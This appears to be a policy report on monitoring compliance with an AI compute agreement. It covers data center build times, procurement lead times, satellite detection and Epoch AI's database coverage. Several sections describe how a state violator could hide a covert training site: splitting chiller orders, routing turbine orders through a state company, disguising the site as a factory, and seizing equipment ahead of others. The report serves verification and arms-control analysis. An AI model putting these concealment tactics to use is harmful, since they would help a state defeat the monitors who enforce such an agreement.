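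Reusing existing buildings does not guarantee fast construction. At Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, the first new chillers appeared in July 2024 and three refitted buildings were operating by September 2025, according to Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's database. xAI completed a larger project in Memphis in less than a third of that time.

Two commercial companies are a poor guide to how fast the Chinese state could build if it were in a hurry, but they do show that we can't assume a Chinese site takes only a few months because the country builds other things quickly. State backing hasn't produced record times elsewhere either. The first gigawatt of the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates should take three years, according to The Circuit's *UAE's Stargate AI project takes shape in partnership with U.S.*

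### Does "one to two years" hold?

For very large campuses on open land in the United States, the estimated build time holds when measured from land clearing to the first working building. Abilene and New Carlisle both took about 16 months to get that far. The estimate is slightly too short for a campus to reach a full gigawatt of capacity, and far too short if measured from the land purchase.

But a three-month training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only tens of megawatts, so sites of that size are a better comparison than gigawatt campuses. Build times for these smaller sites vary much more. The dates below come from Globaia's copy of the database, except for New Jersey's, which come from Knuhtsen and colleagues.

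| Site | IT power at first operation | Start | First operation | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, New Jersey | 25 MW | March 2025 | Oct 2025 | 7 |
| Core42, New York | 16 MW | Oct 2024 | Oct 2025 | 12 |
| CoreWeave, Norway | 42 MW | Jan 2024 | July 2025 | 18 |
| Meta, Los Lunas | 87 MW | July 2024 | March 2026 | 19 |
| Meta, Sarpy | 80 MW | Aug 2024 | Aug 2026 (estimate) | 24 |
| Microsoft, San Antonio | 19 MW | Feb 2022 | July 2024 | 28 |
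| Meta, Gallatin | 87 MW | Sept 2023 | June 2026 (estimate) | 33 |
| Oracle, Batam | 33 MW | July 2022 | May 2025 | 34 |

Half of these sites took two years or more, longer than the first building at Abilene. A second Microsoft site in San Antonio took more than five years. SynMax likewise found that large campuses often finish as fast as smaller facilities, or faster. Smaller sites probably get less money and attention, and some of the older ones may not have started as AI projects. At the Microsoft site in the table, the building was ready before its substation. None of these owners was trying to finish before an inspection.

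A violator would be in a hurry, so the fast end of the range is the better guide for an agreement. That is 7 to 12 months for a site of tens of megawatts on new ground. The first half of the New Jersey building held roughly 28,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months. Its builder was a commercial developer with no previous data center in the United States.

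Setting up a cluster in an existing building with enough power can take only about four months. A monitor who assumes the 18-month median would still expect more than a year of construction when the cluster starts training.

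## How early must power, cooling equipment and chips be secured?

Commercial developers in the United States often have to arrange power a year or more before they clear any land, but they can order cooling equipment and chips closer to the start of construction. If a violator faced the same waits, the first evidence of a covert site would be a request for electricity or an order for a transformer, while satellite images still showed an empty field. But these waits exist because many buyers are competing for limited supply, and a government that controls its own grid and factories may be able to avoid many of them.

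### A schedule for a 150-megawatt site

A 150 MW site could run roughly 100,000 H100s, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. It would be about the size of the first phase at Abilene. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that OpenAI connected that phase to 147 MW within 13 months. Abilene took 16 months to go from land clearing to a working cluster, which is a reasonable guide to how long construction would take.

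Purchasing runs in parallel with that work, so the lead times do not add up. For each item, the developer has to count back from the month in which the site needs it:

latest order date = month the site needs the item − lead time

With Abilene's pace and recent American waits, the schedule looks like this:

| Item | Lead time (months) | Month the site needs it | Latest order, relative to groundbreaking |
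|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 24–60 | 13 | 11–47 months before |
| Large transformer | 29 | 10 | 19 months before |
| Small gas turbines (instead of the grid) | 18–36 | 10 | 8–26 months before |
| Switchgear | 10 | 8 | 2 months before |
| Chillers | 6–11 | 9 | 2 months before to 3 months after |
| Chips | 12–24 | 13 | 11 months before to 1 month after |

Switchgear is the set of switches and breakers that routes power across the site and cuts it off after a fault. The months in the third column are estimates based on Abilene's order of work. The lead time for chips is that of memory, their scarcest component.

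The critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that sets the earliest completion date. Suppose a developer orders everything on the day it breaks ground. The transformer arrives in month 29, and the cluster starts in month 35, after about six more months of work. Finishing the shell three months sooner would not change that date. If a broker found a transformer in 13 months, the transformer and the work that follows it would be finished in month 19, but the cluster would have to wait for its grid connection until month 27 at the earliest. With small gas turbines instead of a grid connection, the site could start in month 24, provided the chips arrived in time.

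A violator would therefore do better to order power equipment before clearing the land. That keeps construction to 16 months, or less with a faster builder, but starts the paper trail a year or two before construction begins. Breaking ground first would leave a half-finished data center visible for much longer.

### Grid connections and transformers

Before connecting a 150 MW customer, a utility has to study how the new load would affect its network, work out which lines and substations to add, and build them. The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) finds that the wait can reach five to ten years in many jurisdictions. American companies typically ask for power within two years, according to Fortune (2026), but some may wait years for full service or have to accept a provisional connection. Electrical Contractor gives an average of seven years for a 100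 MW connection, apparently in Dominion Energy's territory in Virginia, though that figure seems to come from a market-research firm.

Completed projects suggest shorter times, partly because developers choose sites where power is available. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes 22 months from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Each figure averages sites that use the grid with sites that generate their own power.

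Some of the wait for power is procedural, and grid operators can change their procedures. CSIS's *From Bottlenecks to Breakthroughs* describes a 90-day study for large customers designed by the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States. Federal regulators approved the process in January 2026 for customers that bring their own generation (Kahrl and Frick, *Speed to Power*, Berkeley Lab, 2026). *Speed to Power* also discusses faster connections for customers who agree to have their power cut when the network is short of capacity. A training run can save its progress and resume after a pause, so a violator could accept these terms more easily than a hospital.

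The site also needs large transformers to reduce the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level it can distribute. Manufacturers usually build them to order. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that lead times in the United States have risen from about six months to more than two years within four years. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* cites a mid-2025 survey that found average lead times of 128 weeks for power transformers, 144 weeks for the units that connect power plants to the grid, and 44 weeks for switchgear. Waits for high-capacity transformers can reach four years, according to pv magazine (2026).

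A determined buyer can probably get a transformer sooner than average. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker interviewed by Power Magazine, denies that there is a shortage and says he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings. He blames utilities for buying only from familiar manufacturers. Tarver has an interest in this claim, and the magazine could not easily check it. But Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing* reports a similar finding from the consultancy Rystad Energy, that buyers are turning to spare factory capacity in Turkey, China, South Korea and India. A 150 MW site needs only a few large transformers, so its builder could use a supplier too small to help a national utility.

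The shortage could still get worse. A Johns Hopkins study described by Tuddenham finds that if demand stays high, the United States will be almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years, or about 25% short if trade is disrupted. Large transformers need a special steel that only one American mill makes.

### Generating power on site

Many developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by installing gas turbines or gas engines next to the data center. Small turbines generate at a voltage the site can distribute directly, so developers may also avoid waiting for a large transformer, although they still need smaller ones.

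Large turbines take more than five years from order to delivery, according to Utility Dive, while smaller ones take 18 to 36 months. In July, GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) also reports a five-year wait. Siemens Energy has sold its production until fiscal 2028 and is quickly filling its slots for 2029 and 2030, but customers pay extra for faster delivery, according to S&P Global.

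On-site power has saved developers about a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues sorted the American sites in Epoch AI's database by their main power source. Sites with their own generation took an average of 13 months from the start date to first operation, compared with 25 for those on the grid. For new projects they use 18 and 30 months, because queues have lengthened and the database may over-represent unusually fast sites.

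The IEA is less convinced that on-site gas is faster, because turbines are scarce. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter by currentclimatedp, notes that developers have proposed 70 GW of on-site capacity but have only 5.6 GW under construction. But the IEA is considering data centers at scale, while a violator needs equipment for only one site and can buy used turbines, rent mobile ones or outbid other buyers.

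A data center with 150 MW of demand would need 195 to 255 MW of on-site gas capacity, or 8 to 11 turbines of 25 MW each. The IEA calculates that on-site gas capacity has to exceed demand by 30% to 70%, because turbines fail and need maintenance, and the computing load fluctuates.

A developer that generates power on site doesn't have to ask a utility for 150 MW, but it leaves other evidence, including a row of turbines with exhaust stacks and either a gas pipeline or constant fuel deliveries. The exhaust is hot and contains nitrogen oxides. The pipeline can also hold up the project, as at the stalled Oracle campus in New Mexico. Fuel cells produce fewer emissions and are often quicker to install, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, but cost has kept most companies from using them. A government might not mind the cost, though most fuel cells also run on gas. Solar panels need no fuel,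 but supplying 150 MW around the clock would take more than ten square kilometres of them and very large batteries.

### Cooling equipment

Ordinary data centers commonly use about 10 kW per rack, and fans and air conditioning can remove the heat. A rack with 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips uses more than 100 kW, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air alone can't remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to a separate loop of water.

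The site then has to remove the heat from the water. It can do this with chillers, which work like refrigerators. Water-cooled chillers send the heat to cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates, while air-cooled chillers blow outside air over their coils and consume much less water. If 120 MW of the site's power goes to the computers and each air-cooled chiller removes about 2 MW of heat, the site needs 60 of them plus spares.

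Chillers rarely determine how long construction takes. The 18-month construction guide allows 6 to 11 months between ordering equipment with long lead times and installing the chillers. At Colossus 2, where the turbines caused the wait, xAI had its chillers within six months of land clearing, so it either ordered them in advance or received them quickly. The IEA's examples of equipment bottlenecks are transformers and gas turbines.

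Chillers and cooling towers are also standard industrial products. Hospitals, airports, chemical plants and ordinary data centers buy the same models. An order for sixty identical chillers at one address would be unusual, but a buyer could split it among several manufacturers and have them deliver to different warehouses.

The liquid-cooling parts are much more specific, since the metal plates have to fit a particular chip and few customers apart from AI companies and supercomputing centres need them. But server manufacturers usually install the plates during assembly, so they reach the site with the chips and give a monitor no extra notice. Coolant distribution units, the cabinets of pumps and heat exchangers that connect the two loops, usually come separately. They have to be in place before the racks can run, so they are probably the most useful cooling purchase to watch.

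A violator with older chips can do without most of these parts. Many H100 clusters use air cooling inside the building, so the site would need chillers but no cold plates or coolant distribution units. Its racks would hold fewer chips, so the building would have to be larger.

### From wafer to server

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips. A chip factory then prints many copies of a design onto a silicon wafer, which typically takes three to five months. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI chips designed in the United States, and only Samsung and Intel have broadly comparable factories. All three depend on one Dutch company, ASML, for their most advanced printing machines.

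Meanwhile, other factories make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory stacks into one unit. TSMC does most of this packaging, with some help from specialist companies such as ASE and Amkor. Packaging and testing take several more weeks. Finally, one of perhaps a dozen large manufacturers, such as Foxconn or Quanta, builds the chips into servers and racks, then ships them.

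Making a chip takes about half a year if every factory has spare capacity. Factories can make the wafers and memory at the same time, but packaging cannot start without both, so a shortage of either delays the finished chip.

Memory is now the main constraint. Packaging capacity was already limiting supply in 2025, according to the IEA, and a memory shortage followed in the second half of that year. High-bandwidth memory takes three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and AI systems need far more of it than they did in 2023. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new factory takes about two years to open, so the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. The newsletter's summary of the IEA report puts the lead time for high-end memory at one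 to two years.

Buyers with long-term contracts have already reserved much of this production, so they wait less than newcomers. A violator would probably try to get chips through one of them. Its order would be small for the industry. The IEA cites estimates that memory production can support at most 25 GW of AI servers a year, and 120 MW of servers is less than two days of output at that rate.

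The order is easier to notice as a payment. At the IEA's estimate of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, the whole site would cost $6 billion to $7.5 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Bank of America research that puts computing equipment at about 80% of such costs, or roughly $5 billion to $6 billion here.

Developers usually take delivery of chips at the end of construction, because chips lose value in storage. A violator might accept that loss and take delivery early, or might already own the chips when the agreement takes effect. In either case, the construction schedule would no longer end with chip delivery.

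### What the records would tell a monitor

The purchases that come earliest say the least about AI.

| Input | Who has a record of it | Who else buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Utility, grid operator, sometimes a regulator | Factories, cryptocurrency mines, vehicle-charging depots |
| Large transformers | Manufacturers and brokers in many countries | Utilities, power plants, heavy industry |
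| Gas turbines | Three dominant makers of large units, more for small ones; gas suppliers | Power companies, oil and gas producers |
| Chillers and towers | Many manufacturers and installers | Hospitals, airports, factories, ordinary data centers |
| Liquid-cooling parts | Specialist suppliers, server manufacturers | Supercomputing centres |
| AI chips | Designers, TSMC, memory makers, server manufacturers | Lawful AI and cloud companies |

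A request for a grid connection may come years before groundbreaking, but it is hard to pick out from the many others. The queue of large customers in Texas reached about 410 GW in April 2026, according to Electrical Contractor. That equals more than 2,700 sites of 150 MW. Many of these requests are speculative, and developers often file the same project in several places. Texas now requires customers of 75 MW or more to tell the utility about similar requests elsewhere if these might lead them to change or withdraw the project. It also requires large customers to report substantial backup generation, as Kahrl and Frick explain. Both disclosures would help a monitor who had access to them.

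A site just large enough for a three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be well below the Texan threshold and might not enter such a queue. Other thresholds are lower, at 10 MW for high-voltage connections in New York and 1 MW at the utility Portland General Electric. But these rules exist to protect the grid, and a violator who describes the site as a factory would satisfy most of them. The records are also in the violator's own country, often with a utility that the government owns or can silence.

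Turbine orders are easier for foreigners to learn about. Three companies dominate the American market, according to Electrical Contractor, and their governments could ask to see the order books. Some of this information is already for sale. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* describes a database that tracks more than $55 billion of projects with GE Vernova equipment.

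However, the buyer's name may not show that an order is for a data center. Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed an agreement to supply Microsoft with their electricity, according to the industry newsletter Global Data Center Hub (*The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*, 2026). During those two years, the order would have looked like an oil company's investment in power generation. A violator could similarly order turbines through a state energy company.

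Chip records point much more clearly to AI than power or cooling records do, and a handful of companies hold most of them. But they may not exist until after groundbreaking, and they can end with a reseller rather than the final user. Procurement records are therefore most useful when combined. A 150 MW connection for a "warehouse" proves nothing by itself, but if the same address also receives sixty chillers and a shipment of coolant distribution units, an inspector has good reason to ask for a visit. Somebody has to collect and match these records across companies and countries, and commercial databases can do this only for purchases that the buyer hasn't tried to hide.

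### How a state could jump the queue

Commercial developers in the United States have the money and motivation to build quickly, and they already pay for speed, but they still face long waits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW data center in the United States about $550 million over its lifetime, so its owner should be willing to pay double the usual price for electricity to open a year sooner. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, expects transformers to go first to "whoever can pay the highest premium." A government, unlike a commercial developer, can order everyone else to wait.

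Officials in the United Arab Emirates can direct state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that the Chinese system can override local opposition, speed up permits and direct capital. The United States has similar powers in an emergency, since the Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its orders first.

Suppose a state tells its utility to connect the 150 MW site within six months and takes a transformer from another project, which arrives in three months. If the state also has the chips, the start date depends on how long the building takes to construct. The cluster still starts in month 16, but the state can wait until month 7 to order the transformer and the grid connection. Monitors would then lose the year or more of advance notice that power procurement otherwise gives. If the state closed an aluminium smelter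 and gave the smelter's grid connection to the data center, it might not need a new line or a large transformer.

The advantage in actual projects is smaller than this. The estimate for the Emirates is only two months shorter than the American one, and Huawei's first building at Horinger took 20 months. But these were commercial projects, and a government in a hurry might do better. Jumping the queue also creates witnesses, because the customer who loses a transformer and the engineers who have to explain the delay know that somebody took it.

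States also differ in how much of the supply they control. The United States imports most of its large transformers, so its government has no authority over many of the factories that make them. China has transformer factories with spare capacity and generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make.

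Chips are harder to secure. The Emirates do not make advanced chips, so a covert site there would still depend on foreign suppliers. The Carnegie study forecasts that China's AI chip production in 2026 will be only 1% to 2% of American production. If American production is close to the 25 GW a year that memory supply allows, China makes the equivalent of 250 to 500 MW of American servers a year. Matching the computing power of the 150 MW site would take three to six months of China's entire output, and Chinese AI companies would have to go without those chips.

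## What can outsiders see during construction, and when?

Outsiders can usually see a large building site soon after land clearing begins, but they often cannot tell that it will be an AI data center until the cooling equipment goes in. In four cases with good dates, that point came roughly four fifths of the way from groundbreaking to first operation, with one to four months left. Permits, purchase records and informants can point to a site earlier, but the host state controls many of these sources.

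### What each stage looks like from above

Satellite images differ mainly in resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with ten-metre pixels, which are enough to notice that a field has turned into bare earth or that a large roof has appeared. Identifying a substation or a row of generators takes pixels of 50 centimetres or less, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and counting the small fans on a chiller takes about 30 centimetres. Commercial operators sell images for roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. According to Epoch AI, high-resolution images are available only sporadically, while low-resolution images are available about every three days, though clouds can hide the site.

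| Stage | What an outsider can see | What else it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | Bare earth, fences, access roads | Almost any building project |
| Foundations | Outline of the halls, sometimes hints of the planned rack layout | Factory, warehouse |
| Frame, roof and walls | A very large building with a flat, pale roof | Factory, warehouse |
| Power and cooling | Substation, rows of backup generators, chillers or cooling towers | Ordinary data center, some factories |
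| Commissioning | Turning fans, water vapour, heat, parked cars | Ordinary data center, cryptocurrency mine |

Outsiders can find some clues before the cooling equipment arrives. A warehouse usually has trucks and loading areas around its edges, so a huge hall without them deserves a closer look. But builders can add loading docks late or as a disguise.

Huawei's campus at Horinger shows how little land clearing reveals. Crews began clearing three zones on the same day in October 2023, after an official ceremony. Epoch AI reports that two of the zones later received enough cooling for AI work and the third did not. Even an analyst who knew that Huawei was building a data center there could not have told from the clearing which zones were for AI.

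The shell also goes up quickly, and most of the remaining work happens under its roof, where satellite images can't show it. The construction magazine ENR reports that crews at Abilene enclosed each of the first two buildings in less than eight weeks, but that each data hall took about ten months from start to energizing.

Even after a site is finished, outsiders may not be able to tell that its computers are for AI. Scher and Thiergart think analysts using satellites are unlikely to be able to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. Analysts may also struggle to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, though cooling could help them do so. This second distinction matters more, because an undeclared data center would be a violation whatever its chips were used for.

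### Ajman: following a known site

The Federation of American Scientists tested how well imagery can track construction at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna, a large regional developer, is building a 100 MW data center. For the study, a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's database compared dated images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2 with Khazna's announcements.

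An image from 3 May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units near a power station. Khazna had not yet announced the project, and nothing in the image points to a data center. On 15 October Khazna said it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, showing a perimeter and a dark line of disturbed earth. Only a sharper image a month later showed that the dark line was the start of a road.

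Later announcements did not match the images. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but on 3 April workers had not finished the foundations. In late May and June they were still laying what look like concrete slabs, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The author allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna originally planned for the site to be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In November 2025 workers were still installing the roof, and by then Khazna had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

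Imagery was therefore a better measure of progress than the company's press releases. A violator would probably understate its progress instead, by describing a nearly finished data center as a factory or as a project due in two years. Comparing those claims with imagery could expose the deception if the monitor was already watching the site.

At Ajman, the author knew where to look and what Khazna was building, so the case is good evidence that monitors can follow a suspected site but weak evidence that they would have suspected it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones can look too generic.

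### Memphis: counting equipment

The same study used xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis to test whether an analyst can identify equipment at a working data center. Three substations stood around the main building. The local utility had marked two of them on a satellite image it published in July 2024, an 8 MW substation and a future 150 MW one. The third was about the same physical size as the 150 MW one, so the author inferred that it could supply about as much power. This agrees with the utility's announcement in May 2025 that it was building a substation for another 150 MW.

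Imagery also exposed a breach of xAI's permits. According to the study, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from 19 October shows 12 turbines.

Photographs taken from a hired aircraft revealed the 35 turbines. A satellite image could probably have revealed them too, but local people had a reason to look and could compare what they saw with a permit. Flying over a site in another country would normally require that country's consent.

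### Other sources, and what they need from the host

| Source | What it can show | What it needs from the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resolution satellites | Dates of clearing and large roofs | Nothing |
| High-resolution satellites | Substations, generators, cooling units | Nothing |
| Radar satellites | Earthworks and new structures, through cloud and at night | Nothing |
| Thermal satellites | Which equipment is giving off heat | Nothing |
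| Aircraft and drones | The same features in more detail | Access to its airspace |
| Permits | Planned generators, turbines and buildings | A duty to file, and public files |
| Utility filings | Size and date of a power connection | A utility that discloses them |
| Procurement records | Orders for transformers, chillers and chips | Nothing if foreign suppliers cooperate; access to domestic suppliers' books otherwise |
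| Human sources | Purpose, owner and schedule | No consent, but people must be able to talk safely |

Radar would be most useful over cloudy regions, where ordinary cameras can miss weeks of work. It shows only shapes and surfaces, so it would help more in working out when construction happened than what it is for. The Federation of American Scientists leaves the use of radar on data centers to future research.

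Thermal images become useful once equipment runs. The British company SatVu has photographed a large bitcoin-mining campus in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-metre thermal pixels, and the image shows heat from cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). SatVu says such images can show which parts of a site are active. But an analyst could not tell a bitcoin mine from an AI cluster by its heat alone.

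A thermal camera can also show that a site is not ready yet. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* reports that when SynMax flew one over a 50 MW building in Vineland, New Jersey, cooling units covered the roof but were uniformly cold. The building's reported startup date was October 2025. It appears to be the Nebius data center where Knuhtsen and colleagues count the first 25 MW as delivered in about October because the chillers were in place. Installed chillers suggest that a building is nearly ready, but they don't prove that it has started running.

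Permit applications can reveal a data center's design long before there is equipment to photograph. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak power, although many of the largest AI sites now have much less backup. In November 2025 the developer of Oracle's campus in New Mexico applied for permits for two gas power plants, one with 34 turbines. The gas company's later application for a pipeline stated how much gas the campus would need.

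A state can keep such filings from the public and forbid the kind of posts that help analysts follow commercial sites. For example, an executive leading the Nebius project in New Jersey discussed its delays on LinkedIn, and Elon Musk has posted details of both Colossus sites on X. For a covert project, the equivalent would be an informant or a whistleblower, who could explain what the building was for before any cooling equipment arrived.

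Baker and colleagues suggest gathering information from suppliers of specialised data center components, using both their public statements and documents they disclose privately. They also propose borrowing design verification from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that a nuclear plant matches its declared design. Similar checks could reveal hidden rooms in a declared data center, but only if the host lets inspectors in.

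### How Epoch AI finds a site and estimates its power

Epoch AI's researchers usually check company announcements, news, social media and databases for leads before they search satellite images. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that resembled Amazon's in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while examining Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio.

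To separate a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory, Epoch AI looks for a combination of three features:

- cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, usually rectangular units with fans on top
- backup generators in a row beside the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks
- a substation nearby, which in China often stands inside a plain rectangular building with cables coming out.

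None of these signs is decisive alone. Factories also have substations, and hospitals also have backup generators. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, so satellite images may show only their cooling towers. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one such building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

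Once the researchers have found the cooling units, they count them and estimate how much heat each can remove. They base this on the number and diameter of the fans and the floor area of the unit, using statistical relationships from the specifications of hundreds of products. The rest is simple arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

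The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting rather than the computers. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for the site's remaining overheads and is 1.2 by default for a Google site.

The researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, at one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling. Because cooling capacity lies between IT power and total power, the building's IT power should be between about 175 and 210 MW.

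Product specifications suggest that real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Observed errors have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as a chip count, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those references, so errors on unfamiliar designs are probably larger. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

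Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, and the model produced an estimate of 1.5 GW for a building far too small to have that capacity. For Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists reports estimates of about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

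An error of a factor of two in estimated power matters only when the estimate is close to what a training run needs. A three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 32 to 48 MW with H100s. If the model estimates 150 MW, the true figure is probably between 75 and 300 MW, and the site could perform the run anywhere in that range. If it estimates 50 MW, the true figure is probably between 25 and 100 MW, and analysts can't tell from the images alone whether the site is big enough.

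Chips add more uncertainty. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because the number, type and power use of the chips are hard to determine from them. Epoch AI has since answered much of the objection about power, but it infers the chip type mainly from the owner's known purchases. A covert site would have no known owner, and its chips might be smuggled or come from old stock. The monitor could still estimate an upper limit on the site's computing speed by assuming it uses the most efficient chips available.

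### How much of the build remains?

A cautious analyst would call a site a likely AI data center once a large hall has substantial cooling equipment next to it or on its roof. The table applies that standard to Abilene, Colossus 2, Horinger and New Jersey, using the start and operating dates given earlier.

| Site | Start to first operation | Cooling visible | Time left | Share of build left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
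| Nebius, New Jersey | 7 months | Sept 2025 | about 1 month | 14% |
| Colossus 2 | nearly 8 months | early Sept 2025 | about 6 weeks | 18% |
| Abilene, first building | 16 months | late June 2025 | 3 months | 19% |
| Horinger, first building | 20 months | late Feb 2025 | 3½ months | 17% |

These figures are probably somewhat low. Except for New Jersey's, they count from an image that shows the cooling already largely in place, so the first units must have arrived earlier. The New Jersey image shows chillers just going onto the roof, but its one-month figure may also be too short if the cold chillers at Vineland mean that the building started running after October. The 18-month construction guide has chillers going in during months 9 to 12, which would leave 6 to 9 months until completion.

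If a data center's cooling equipment sits on the roof, it can't be installed until the roof is built, so outsiders who rely on seeing it get at most the time between roof completion and first operation as warning. Epoch AI's default for that interval is five months, and Abilene's first building took at least nine. Probably a fifth to a third of the construction time remains when a site becomes recognisable, which is three to five months for a 16-month project. If a violator built as fast as the developer in New Jersey, outsiders would have six to ten weeks.

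Analysts can suspect a site before they can identify it as a data center. If they saw a hall the size of Abilene's going up beside a new substation, they would have reason to ask about it before any chillers arrived. Acting that early, they would also have to consider many ordinary warehouses and factories, but an informant or a matching order for coolant distribution units would help narrow the search.

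These estimates also depend on someone looking at the right time. Epoch AI's page on Horinger lists seven high-resolution images, and its construction log has no entry between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026. That gap of almost nine months is longer than the recognisable period at any site in the table. Epoch AI expects that, 80% of the time, its dates for first operation are within three months of the true date for the largest sites and within six months for the others. That is accurate enough for studying the industry, but if a monitor has only three months of warning, a three-month error could use up all of that time.

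More frequent images would fix much of this. A monitor could use free images to list every large clearing, then buy high-resolution images of only those places. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, which is too much for many researchers. Checking 1,000 clearings once a month at $1,000 per image would cost $12 million a year, which a government could afford.

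Satellite images are easier to get than the attention needed to examine them. SynMax first reported no visible clearing at a planned 40 MW data center in Airdrie, near Glasgow. A fuller review of its archive showed that crews had cleared the land in January 2026 and that the first structures had appeared on 24 June, according to SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report*. The company initially missed the clearing even though it already knew where the project was, and a violator's site could be just as small.

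### How much of the world's computing power has Epoch AI found?

Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That is about triple its share at launch in November 2025, when it included 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. Epoch AI put that initial share at about 15%, although the rounded numbers give closer to 17%. By 31 March 2026 the share had risen to 26%, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten apply the older 15% to the March total, so they understate Epoch AI's coverage at that date.

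According to Epoch AI, the share reached 44% across 86 sites in September, and the latest count is 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. Some of the increase comes from new data centers, but much of it comes from a wider search. For example, the buildings abroad that Epoch AI added often already existed when it looked for them.

Epoch AI's methods might find a much smaller share of covert sites than 46%, because most of the sites in the database have owners who announced them, filed permits or talked to reporters.

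Intelligence agencies could find more than 46%. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest data centers and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so some of the missing capacity is in places it has not tried to catalogue. It thinks few data centers are larger than the ones it has found, but says it may have missed a large one outside the United States. Many sites below 100 MW are also missing, and together they could hold a lot of chips.

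Commercial trackers already cover more sites. SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* describes weekly monitoring of more than 680 locations with satellites and thermal drones. Knuhtsen and colleagues measure construction with a model trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images, whereas the Federation of American Scientists considers automatic detection mostly conceptual so far. Both companies sell their data and have reason to advertise its coverage, but their work suggests that more staff and money would find more sites.

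Governments also have sources that a research institute lacks. They can direct their own satellites at a suspicious site, intercept communications, recruit informants and compel domestic suppliers to disclose their records. Scher and Thiergart also mention geophysical sensors that agencies already use to look for underground construction.

Chip ownership records show roughly what better access might achieve. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 78%, to the company that owned them, but could place only 26% in a known data center. An agency that could demand delivery addresses from those companies would locate many of the missing chips. It would still have to find the remaining 4.5 million, of which Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

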